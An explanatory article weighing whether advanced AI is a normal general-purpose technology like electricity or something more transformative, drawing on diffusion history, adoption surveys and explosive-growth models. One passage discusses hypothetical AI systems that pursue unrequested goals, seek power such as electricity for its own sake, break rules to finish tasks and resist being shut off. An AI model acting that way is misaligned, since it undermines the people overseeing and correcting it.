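# Is advanced AI unlike earlier technologies? The case that it is more transformative and more dangerous

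## The claim that AI is a different kind of technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a contract or writing a program. Many researchers think AI is a different kind of technology from steam power, electricity and the computer, with which economists usually group it. Earlier machines changed the world while people still did the inventing and most of the work. A machine that took over both would have no precedent, and neither would one that pursued its own aims. The disagreement matters for policy because a government that expects AI to resemble electricity will prepare for slow change and familiar kinds of accident, while one that expects something stranger will want to act before it arrives.

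Electricity and the computer are general-purpose technologies, which means that most of the economy uses them and they prompt further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term into use in the early 1990s. Syverson (2026) describes AI as "plausibly the newest general purpose technology". Earlier ones sped up productivity growth. Syverson thinks AI could do the same, but cannot yet tell from economy-wide data whether it is having any effect.

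"Transformative AI" sets a higher bar. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It means AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three tests, any one of which is enough:

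- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- They could perform, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser says most readers underestimate how large a change this is. He charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any that followed the Black Death, the two world wars, or the later "industrial revolutions" that people usually credit to electricity and computers. So a technology can be as important as electricity and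 still not be transformative in this sense. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise puts the changes that business consultants were then forecasting, some of them compared to electricity, far below Karnofsky's threshold.

### What an AI model and an AI agent are

In an ordinary computer program, people write the rules. The programmers of Deep Blue, a chess computer of the 1990s, wrote rules for scoring a position, such as how many points to give for capturing a queen. A present-day AI model is instead a very large set of numbers, the connection strengths of an artificial neural network, which together turn an input into an output. The numbers start out random, and a training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts them a little after each attempt at a task so that what worked becomes more likely. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* gives the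 example of AlphaZero, which began with random chess moves and became very strong by playing against itself. The models behind today's chatbots learn first by predicting the next piece of text in a huge amount of writing, and then from ratings of their answers and from tasks with checkable results. Developers can measure what these models do well, but they can't simply look at the numbers to see why.

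An AI agent is a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Software around the model lets it open files, run programs or browse the web, and feeds the result of each action back to it. An agent told to repair a faulty program might read the code, change a line, run a test, see it fail and try something else. The agent chooses these steps itself, within any limits the user has set.

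### The two camps

Karnofsky is among those who expect a break with the past. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about half by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson called it "plausible but far from certain" that the world economy would grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate, before 2100. Davidson also found long stagnation plausible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the camp's most famous idea, superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human beings in virtually every field. The case for a break does not depend on superintelligence, and Karnofsky chose the wider term "transformative AI" to include systems that outperform people in only a few important fields.

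Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They later summarized their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), arguing that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that the long series of steps between a new capability and its effect on society gives people many chances to intervene. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Robert Atkinson's think tank in Washington, is more doubtful about the size of the change. Its *AI Is Much More Evolutionary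 Than Revolutionary* questions whether AI will match even electricity, and traces AI's core ideas back to the 1930s and 1940s. That history supports ITIF's case less than ITIF suggests, because a technology can improve in small steps for ninety years and eventually do something no machine did before.

The camps disagree less about the size of AI's effects than their slogans suggest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution", which comes close to Karnofsky's first definition. The camps dispute how the change would come about and who or what would be in charge of it.

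### Four claims inside one

"AI is different" combines four claims: that AI can replace human labour in general and not only in particular tasks, that it can invent, that its effects arrive faster, and that it can act on aims nobody gave it. Each could be true while another is false. AI might take over nearly all work, but over sixty years. An agent might pursue an aim of its own and have no economic importance. The economic and safety arguments in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide overlap little, so a reader can accept one set without the other. The four claims are still linked, because a machine that could do all human work could do research, and the main theoretical case for very fast growth depends on automated invention.

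Looms, tractors and spreadsheets each took over certain tasks, and people moved to others. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) assumes the same will happen with AI. It argues that replacing workers raises productivity more than giving them AI helpers, because the replaced workers are free to do other jobs. That works only if there are other jobs for which employers still want people. The blogger theahura's *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) argues that there won't be. If AI does everything better than a person, and whoever does a job better ends up doing it, then AI will take the existing jobs, any new jobs that appear as a result, and so on without end.

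The logic holds, but both premises are open to question. For the first, theahura describes a mechanism in which developers pay people to record themselves doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings. The second leaves out cost. If computing power is scarce, it may be more profitable to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people, even work that AI could do better. Karnofsky's test is more careful about cost because it requires AI to do the work at about the price of a human worker. Evidence for general replacement would be displaced workers in many unrelated occupations who find nothing to move to, along with a fall in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Steady employment and wages in places where AI already does the old tasks well would be evidence against it. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's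 CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact on the US labour market as of July 2026. Anthropic sells AI models, so McCrory is unlikely to be biased against the technology. The finding is good evidence that general replacement had not begun by then, but weak evidence about what more capable systems will do.

Machines that help with invention are not new either. Microscopes and computers made research cheaper, and economists call such technologies "inventions in the method of invention". But people still had to come up with the ideas, and the number of people limited how many ideas there were. In a 2021 essay, Karnofsky imagines AI that removes this limit by performing every human activity that science and engineering need. Such systems could find cheaper ways to build more of themselves, and the added systems would then have more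 ideas. Karnofsky argues that ordinary computers never started this loop because each round had to wait for a person at some point.

To support the claim, AI would have to choose worthwhile questions, carry out the work and reach results that experts accept, in many fields and without people filling the gaps. If some of this work still required people, that would count against the claim. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky says the weakest part of the whole argument is the chance that AI automates only 99 percent of what research requires. The missing 1 percent could then limit the pace of everything else. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research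 papers that AI agents produced. That result could go out of date in months, and they intend to repeat the trial regularly with newer models.

The claim about speed concerns effects on the economy and daily life, not how quickly the models improve. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI because organisations change slowly, however good the models become. One useful measure of these effects is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines the year to the first quarter of 2026, when US output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 percent and seemed to be booming. After a correction for firms working their existing resources harder, total factor productivity had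 grown by 0.07 percent. This counts against the claim so far, though Syverson cautions that AI is new and the measurements are poor. A clear rise in the corrected figure within a few years, led by industries that use AI, would support the claim. Growth of 30 percent a year would settle the question, but the claim could be true with much slower growth.

Boilers can explode and reactors can melt down, but the worry is that an AI system might also pursue aims of its own and resist an engineer trying to shut it off. This could happen because training reinforces whatever produced good results, and developers may not see what the system has learned to pursue along the way. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI system trained to do research. Technical progress often leaves it controlling more electric power, so it scores well when that happens and comes to seek electric power for its own sake. Human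 evolution is a precedent, since it selected people for passing on their genes, yet many care more about status or pleasure.

An agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned job has chosen a means nobody wanted, which is dangerous but does not show that it has a new goal. Stronger evidence would be agents that pursue the same unrequested goal in different settings and work around obstacles, where neither their instructions nor a flaw in the set-up explains the behaviour. The claim would be weaker if such behaviour faded as instructions and training improved, even in more capable models. Going by their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor would not treat the claim as decisive even if it were true, because they think people can control AI systems from outside without first getting the systems' aims right. The argument that AI would be a rival agent depends mainly on whether such control would work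 against a very capable opponent.

### Whether history is a fair guide

All this assumes that comparison with earlier technologies can teach something. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, a forum post from May, complains that people who fear AI never accept such lessons. If someone argues that people can perhaps control AIs because rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any rebel. If someone doubts that AI would single-mindedly maximise anything, since humans and chimpanzees do not, they reply that enough intelligence would find a way to do so. No firm is sacking its programmers to buy more computing power, which suggests that AI is not yet improving itself, but they reply that a slightly better system would get round whatever limits current ones.

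AgentMa identifies three moves behind these answers. The first puts the future system in a class with no past members. The second assumes that intelligence can overcome every obstacle. The third describes the system so loosely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way the argument needs. The premise becomes "self-sealing", and people who agree on the facts can put the risk at 1 percent or at 50. AgentMa adds that such reasoning has a poor record. Scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so armchair deductions about a machine without precedent should be even less reliable.

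This is a fair criticism of much writing about AI, including theahura's induction, but it does not follow that history should settle the question. Vivek S, a commenter on the post, accepts past technologies as a guide to how fast AI will spread, but not to whether it will automate all mental work. Electricity and television did not do that, and nobody had a reason to think they could. AI, which can draft a contract, has a much clearer mechanism for doing it. The failure of earlier technologies to replace lawyers is therefore not evidence about whether AI will.

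A growth rate of 30 percent a year looks absurd against the last 150 years, when income per head in the leading economies grew by about 2 percent a year, but less so against the last ten thousand. In the estimates that Davidson uses, growth of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3 percent. The older figures are much less reliable, and Davidson gives the recent record more weight for the near future. Still, this argument for a break rests on historical data, so AgentMa's charge of escaping every comparison does not apply to it.

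The case for continuity also risks being unfalsifiable. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis strikes many readers as "almost tautological", and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. But they have also made predictions that could fail. In their guide, they repeat their predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also concede there that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

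Splitting the unfalsifiable slogan "AI is different" into separate claims likewise makes the other side's case testable. Productivity figures up to early 2026, for example, counted against the claim that AI's effects arrive faster. Even AgentMa's remark about programmers and computing power can be checked, since it describes something firms might start doing next year. But anyone whose prediction fails can still say it will come true with the next, more capable system. Predictions with dates, such as Karnofsky's probabilities for 2036 and 2060, make this harder. Dates help least with the claim about AI's aims, because nobody can safely test an AI that is able to defeat all human control. The evidence has to come from weaker systems, and the camps disagree partly about how far it applies to stronger ones.

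## Electricity and computers: how fast new technologies spread

Economists usually use electricity to judge how long a new technology takes to change an economy. Records from American factories show when electric motors arrived, what they replaced and when production improved. The large gains in production came roughly forty years after the first power stations, and people who expect AI to spread slowly think the reasons for that delay still apply.

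### The electric factory

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factories that electricity first entered. A steam engine or water wheel turned a metal shaft about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts and shorter shafts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

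Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. For years, most just replaced the engine with a big motor. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some factories began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft that drove one group of machines. A department could then stop its own motor when it had no work, and the factory typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so this saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

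The last step was to give every machine its own motor. This was a poor way to save power, because each motor had to cope with its machine's heaviest load. A factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as before, and the installation usually cost somewhat more. But the machines no longer had to line up with the drive shafts, so owners could arrange them in the order in which the work passed through them, run cranes where the belts had hung, and move one machine without disturbing the rest. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A superintendent at the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. These accounts came from satisfied early adopters talking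 to engineers, so the typical gain was probably smaller, but it was clearly worth far more than any savings on coal.

So engineers understood the main advantage by 1901, but electric motors supplied only 25 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1909, up from under 5 percent in 1899. The share then passed half in 1919 and reached 78 percent in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start largely to the old shaft-driven factories, which still worked and were not worth demolishing. Electricity from central power stations also stayed expensive until around the First World War, when regional utilities grew large and escaped regulation by individual towns. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plant, and many could finally build single-storey factories around the motors.

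Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. The improvement occurred in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

Electricity was only part of the cause of the productivity surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a new reason to use labour well and keep experienced workers. David and Wright think the surge came from the combination of electrification and more expensive labour. Forty years is therefore an unreliable guide to how long AI will take, since nobody knows how long the gains from electricity would have taken if labour had stayed cheap.

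Paul David made the delay famous in a short 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. As the History News Network retells it, light bulbs were on the market by 1879 and London and New York had power stations two years later, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity had made businesses more efficient. Only 3 percent of American homes had electric light that year, according to *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*. David wanted to persuade economists who were disappointed with computers that they were living through something like 1900.

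### Steam was slower, computers perhaps faster

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam then added to British productivity growth, from the growth in steam power per worker and the fall in its cost. Between 1870 and 1910, for instance, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at 1900 prices. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use, that saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84 percent of national income. Spread over the forty years, this saving added only about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

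Steam's total contribution, including railways, peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Crafts put the lag at about 80 years after Watt's engine, compared with about 40 for electricity. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts steam's peak at about a hundred years after Watt. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as larger and better-placed factories, but Crafts thinks these also came mainly after 1850.

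Steam, unlike electricity, spread slowly for decades mostly because the engines weren't good enough. Watt's engine burned two and a half times as much coal for the same power as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, which had to wait for better boilers. Water wheels remained good value, and steam did not match them as a source of power in Britain until 1830. Rapid technical progress in AI would shorten a delay like steam's, but it might do little about one like electricity's, which came from old factories and old habits.

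Computers raised the same puzzle in the 1980s. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists began to call this the productivity paradox. David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, argued from the parallel with electricity that the gains would come once businesses had reorganised around computers. American productivity growth sped up in the second half of the 1990s, and Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed much of the improvement to information technology.

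In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts doubts that there was ever much of a paradox. Computers and telecommunications already added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to Britain's in any period. Crafts is more puzzled that economists had expected larger gains sooner. This fits David's account better than it seems to, because the early gains were respectable by historical standards and the later ones were larger.

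Past delays are a poor guide to how long AI will take, because they depend on the start date chosen. Steam took 80 years or more and electricity took 40. Computers took about 25 years counted from the first microprocessors to the boom of the 1990s, which would suggest perhaps 15 for AI if delays keep shrinking. But counted from the first commercial computers, around 1951, computers took more than 40 years, as long as electricity. AI's start date is also unclear, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 but the field is some 70 years old.

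### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI by dividing its progress into four stages, a scheme they borrow from older research on how innovations spread. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product and learns what it is good for. Diffusion is the wider spread through the economy, as organisations, laws and ways of working adapt.

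Each stage has its own speed limit:

- **Invention:** Researchers must find new ideas, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers may be particularly bad at finding new paradigms.
- **Innovation:** A model has to become dependable. One that answers a customer correctly nine times in ten does well on a test, but a company can't leave it alone to issue refunds. Narayanan's slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay describe a "big gap between models and products".
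- **Adoption:** People change their habits slowly, though fairly predictably.
- **Diffusion:** Many parties may have to agree on a change before anyone benefits, which makes this stage the hardest to predict. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see what the lack of modernization costs.

Because of these limits, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay forecasts a wait of decades. A better model speeds up only the first two stages. The essay predicts the longest wait where mistakes are dangerous. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the essay's evidence that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools.

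*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that AI is entering an economy full of earlier technology, which has already sped up the easy parts of most work. The parts that remain slow are often held back by regulation or some other outside constraint. In law, AI may help both sides produce more without benefiting society, because each has to keep up with the other. In economists' weak-link model, a formal version of this argument about bottlenecks, one slow but essential task limits total output.

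### How AI compares at the same age

By one measure AI has spread unusually fast. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, by August 2024. The internet had reached 20 percent after two years and the personal computer 20 percent after three. A year later Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, put AI at 54.6 percent. By May 2026 it had reached 62 percent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

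At work, generative AI's lead over the PC was small at first. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, while 25 percent used PCs after three. The lead has since widened. About three years after ChatGPT's launch, 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and by the second quarter of 2026 the figure was 45.2 percent, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* also finds that AI has spread faster at work than the PC did.

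These comparisons count from each technology's first mass-market product, which for the PC means IBM's 1981 machine. They also compare an expensive computer with a website that many people use for free. And they measure only whether people use the technology, not how much. An office worker who got a PC in 1984 might have used it all day, while many people who use AI for work use it for a few minutes a week.

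Other counts produce very different results. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) measure use by firms. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of workers and a survey of business executives. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports figures in hours.

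| What the survey counts (United States) | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% | April–June 2026 | FRED |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39% | April–June 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Firms that use AI | 17–20% | December 2025–May 2026 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| The same, with firms weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025–January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
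| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Work hours in which AI helps | 6.3% | April–June 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Work hours that AI saves | 2.2% | April–June 2026 | FRED Blog |

Allen thinks the gap between 18 and 78 percent comes mainly from firm size. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, so a count of firms mostly reflects very small businesses. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1 percent of the total, but they employ more than half of all workers and use AI the most. Firm size can't explain the whole gap, though, because when the Census researchers weighted their figure by employment, it rose only from 18 to 32 percent.

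Much of the remaining difference between surveys probably comes from how people interpret the question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed the question to cover any business function, the share of manufacturers reporting AI use more than doubled. Executives may also feel some pressure to say that their firm uses AI. Among workers, about 41 percent used AI for their jobs in late 2025, while only 32 percent worked at firms that reported using it. If both surveys are right, a fair number of people were using AI at firms that didn't know about it or didn't think it worth mentioning.

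For economic effects, hours matter more than the number of users. The share of work hours that AI saves rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent in a little under two years. If workers had used all the time saved to produce more, this would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, half of what computers added in 1974–90. The true figure is probably lower, because workers estimate the savings themselves and may spend the time on something else. *Three Years to Everywhere* cites a survey from February 2026 in which more than 80 percent of companies using AI reported no measurable effect on productivity. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI, but could not establish that AI was the cause.

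AI use is also limited within occupations. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did with AI. More than 20 percent of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but use exceeded 70 percent in only one occupation in six, and for no single task. People doing nearly the same job therefore differ widely in their use of AI. These differences may not last, because workers with more experience of AI use it for more tasks, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in learning to use it at all.

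AI looks least like a slow technology when measured by spending. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $412 billion in 2025, about 1.31 percent of American GDP, according to TechInformed. This investment reflects what sellers expect rather than what customers do, but heavy early investment has brought earlier gains before. By 1855 the capital in Britain's railways equalled 30 percent of GDP, and in Crafts's estimates they made their largest contribution to growth relatively quickly. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reported in October 2026 that among OpenAI researchers, who are some of the heaviest users, the value of coding agent use was doubling roughly every month. Most people use AI far less. Only about a quarter of those who use generative AI do so every day, and firms expect the share using any AI to rise by a net 4 percentage points over the next three years.

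### Whether AI can skip the wait

Critics of the slow view argue that the comparison with electricity leaves out what is new about AI. Homes had to be wired before people could use electricity in them, and PYMNTS's *Study Finds Americans Make AI a Daily Habit at Record Speed* recounts that the share of American homes with wiring rose from one in seven in 1910 to seven in ten by 1930. By contrast, 96 percent of American adults are already online and can use a new AI model the day it is released. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

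Narayanan and Kapoor accept that release is now almost instant, and think this has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". In their September 2025 guide, they say it feels much faster than it is because people must now decide about each new use as soon as they hear of it, whereas high prices and slow connections once delayed that decision for years. Quick access also doesn't mean that people use a technology much. They dismiss the popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months because it mostly shows curious people trying a free product. A year later the number had apparently only doubled. They also discount a survey in which most doctors said they used AI, because this included having it type up dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

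The guide's most striking figure is that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. This is weaker evidence that people's habits change slowly than the guide suggests, because users had to pick these models from a menu. As the guide notes, use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, and the rise took only days.

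Better evidence for their view comes from Europe, where people can use the same chatbots as Americans. The St. Louis Fed found that early in 2026, 43.0 percent of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 36.3 percent in Britain and 25.6 percent in Italy. Americans spent 5.2 percent of their working hours using it, more than three times the share in Germany. Something other than access must therefore be slowing adoption in Europe.

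AI may also be able to help install itself. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems, or replace those systems. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Old software closely resembles the serviceable old factory, which worked well enough that nobody could justify replacing it. If replacing old software takes days, David and Wright's explanation for the long delay is much weaker, at least for software.

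Bun was a favourable case, though, because the old program showed exactly what the new one had to do and few people had to agree to the change. A hospital that wants to replace its records system must also retrain nurses, satisfy regulators and keep treating patients. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models. That is evidence against the idea that AI can install itself, but agents have improved a great deal since then, and this is the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case that newer models could most easily make out of date. They promised a fuller analysis of the speed of diffusion and planned to publish a book in 2027. Narayanan said in 2026 that AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, but this is consistent with the forecast that it will take decades to spread, since the steam engine took most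 of a century.

The critics' most important argument is that AI may fit a job without anyone redesigning the workplace, because an agent could read email, join online meetings and use the same programs as the human employee it replaces. The history of electricity seems to give reason for doubt, since the big motor in the basement also fitted the old factory without a redesign and achieved very little.

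But the electric motor replaced only the factory's engine. Driving the machinery cost less than a tenth of total production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth, so even free power would have saved a factory little until its owner rearranged it. Workers' pay is about 60 percent of American national income, so a system that could do whole jobs at a much lower cost would save a great deal even before firms reorganized. Electricity is therefore a good guide to AI that takes over parts of jobs, which is how most people use it in 2026, and a much weaker guide to AI that can take over entire jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that most jobs depend on other people's work, and that a firm staffed by AI would still have to wait for its regulators, suppliers and customers.

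## The US economy since 1950: whether automation makes growth explode

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Income fell below this trend in the Depression and returned to it with the Second World War, but no invention has changed the long-run growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) lists inventions that might have changed it, including electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. The computer is the most puzzling case. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

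Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, thinks AI might be one more invention on this list. The great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI would only hold it at 2 percent for a while longer. In slides for a talk in May 2026, he called this view pessimistic but possible. He also thinks growth could speed up a great deal, because none of the earlier inventions could do everything a worker does.

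### Why replacing workers could make growth explode

An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but not more workers. Suppose it has machines worth $300 and produces $100 of goods a year. It spends $25 of that on new machines, while wear and tear destroys 5 percent of the old ones, or $15 worth. At the end of the year it has machines worth $310, 3.3 percent more than before. Output rises by only about a third as much, because the number of workers has stayed the same and they already had most of the equipment they could use. Each further round of saving adds less. Once the machines are worth five times a year's output, all the saving goes to replacing worn-out ones and growth stops. In practice, better technology has kept growth going by letting the same workers produce more.

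Suppose that machines can do everything workers do. An extra machine no longer needs a person to run it, so 3.3 percent more machines produce 3.3 percent more goods, and the next round of saving is also 3.3 percent larger. Output equals A times capital, where A is what a dollar's worth of machinery produces in a year. The growth rate is the saving rate divided by the ratio of capital to output, minus depreciation. With 25 percent saving, a ratio of 3 and 5 percent depreciation, the economy grows 3.3 percent a year indefinitely, even without new ideas.

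That growth is steady, not explosive, but it is very sensitive to A. If A doubles, the same $300 of machines produce $200 of goods, and the economy saves $50. After $15 of wear, the stock of machines grows by $35, or 11.7 percent. Explosive growth of 30 percent a year would require A to be 4.2 times its original value. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at 3 percent growth and every two or three years at 30 percent. If A keeps rising, so does the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and imagine robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

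The ratio of 3 comes from an economy in which people do most of the work, and nobody knows what it would be if machines did all of it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tried to estimate it from the price of computing. On one estimate of the human brain's computing power, the hardware and electricity for a digital worker cost about $15,000. An economy that saved a fifth of its income could then grow by 30 percent a year with no further improvement in technology. If the brain does ten times as much computing, which is also a credible estimate, that growth rate was out of reach at 2023 prices, though the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. A spot-welding robot cost around $100,000, and if every digital worker needed one, no normal rate of saving would be enough for 30 percent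 growth.

Some output also pays for research, which raises A. The estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use implies that doubling research eventually raises productivity by only about 25 percent, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. That is enough to start an explosion once machines do all the work, including the research. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, and the extra research adds a quarter on top, so output reaches two and a half times its earlier level. Because output grows faster than the stock of machines, each round of saving expands that stock by a larger percentage than the last. Even if land and minerals ran short, so that twice the machines produced only 60 percent more, the gain from research would be just enough for output to double.

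Davidson thinks a loop of this kind drove growth for most of history, with people instead of machines. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Since then the number of researchers has grown about fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and growth has held steady. AI would restore the loop because output could again buy more researchers.

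Automating production matters more to this argument than automating research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if machines did all the research but people still had to make the goods, the long-run growth rate of technology would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, perhaps after a temporary burst. That result depends on average estimates for the whole economy. Research on computer chips and software has had much higher returns, so a faster feedback loop within AI research remains possible.

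Trammell and Korinek also doubt that natural resources would limit growth much, because less than 5 percent of income goes to their owners. In a simple model where 5 percent of income goes to the owners of resources and the rest to the owners of machines, technical progress of 1 percent a year produces growth of 20 percent a year. When a third of income goes to the owners of machines, roughly as it does now, the same progress produces growth of 1.5 percent.

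Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They report that Davidson's figure was 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Most economists have been far more sceptical. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert saw at least a 90 percent chance that income per head would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. The organisers showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI, so the survey is better evidence of economists' default assumptions than of their views on this argument.

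### Weak links

Machines have been taking over people's work for 150 years without causing explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain this with weak links, essential tasks that limit total output however cheap the others become. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who named his "O-ring" model after the rubber seal whose failure was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however well the other parts worked.

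In Jones and Tonetti's model, all production consists of a fixed list of tasks. Either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. More of one task does little to make up for less of another, so a hospital with unlimited free software still needs nurses. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, at 0.3. At any value below 1, every task is essential, so an infinite amount of some tasks still yields a finite amount of output.

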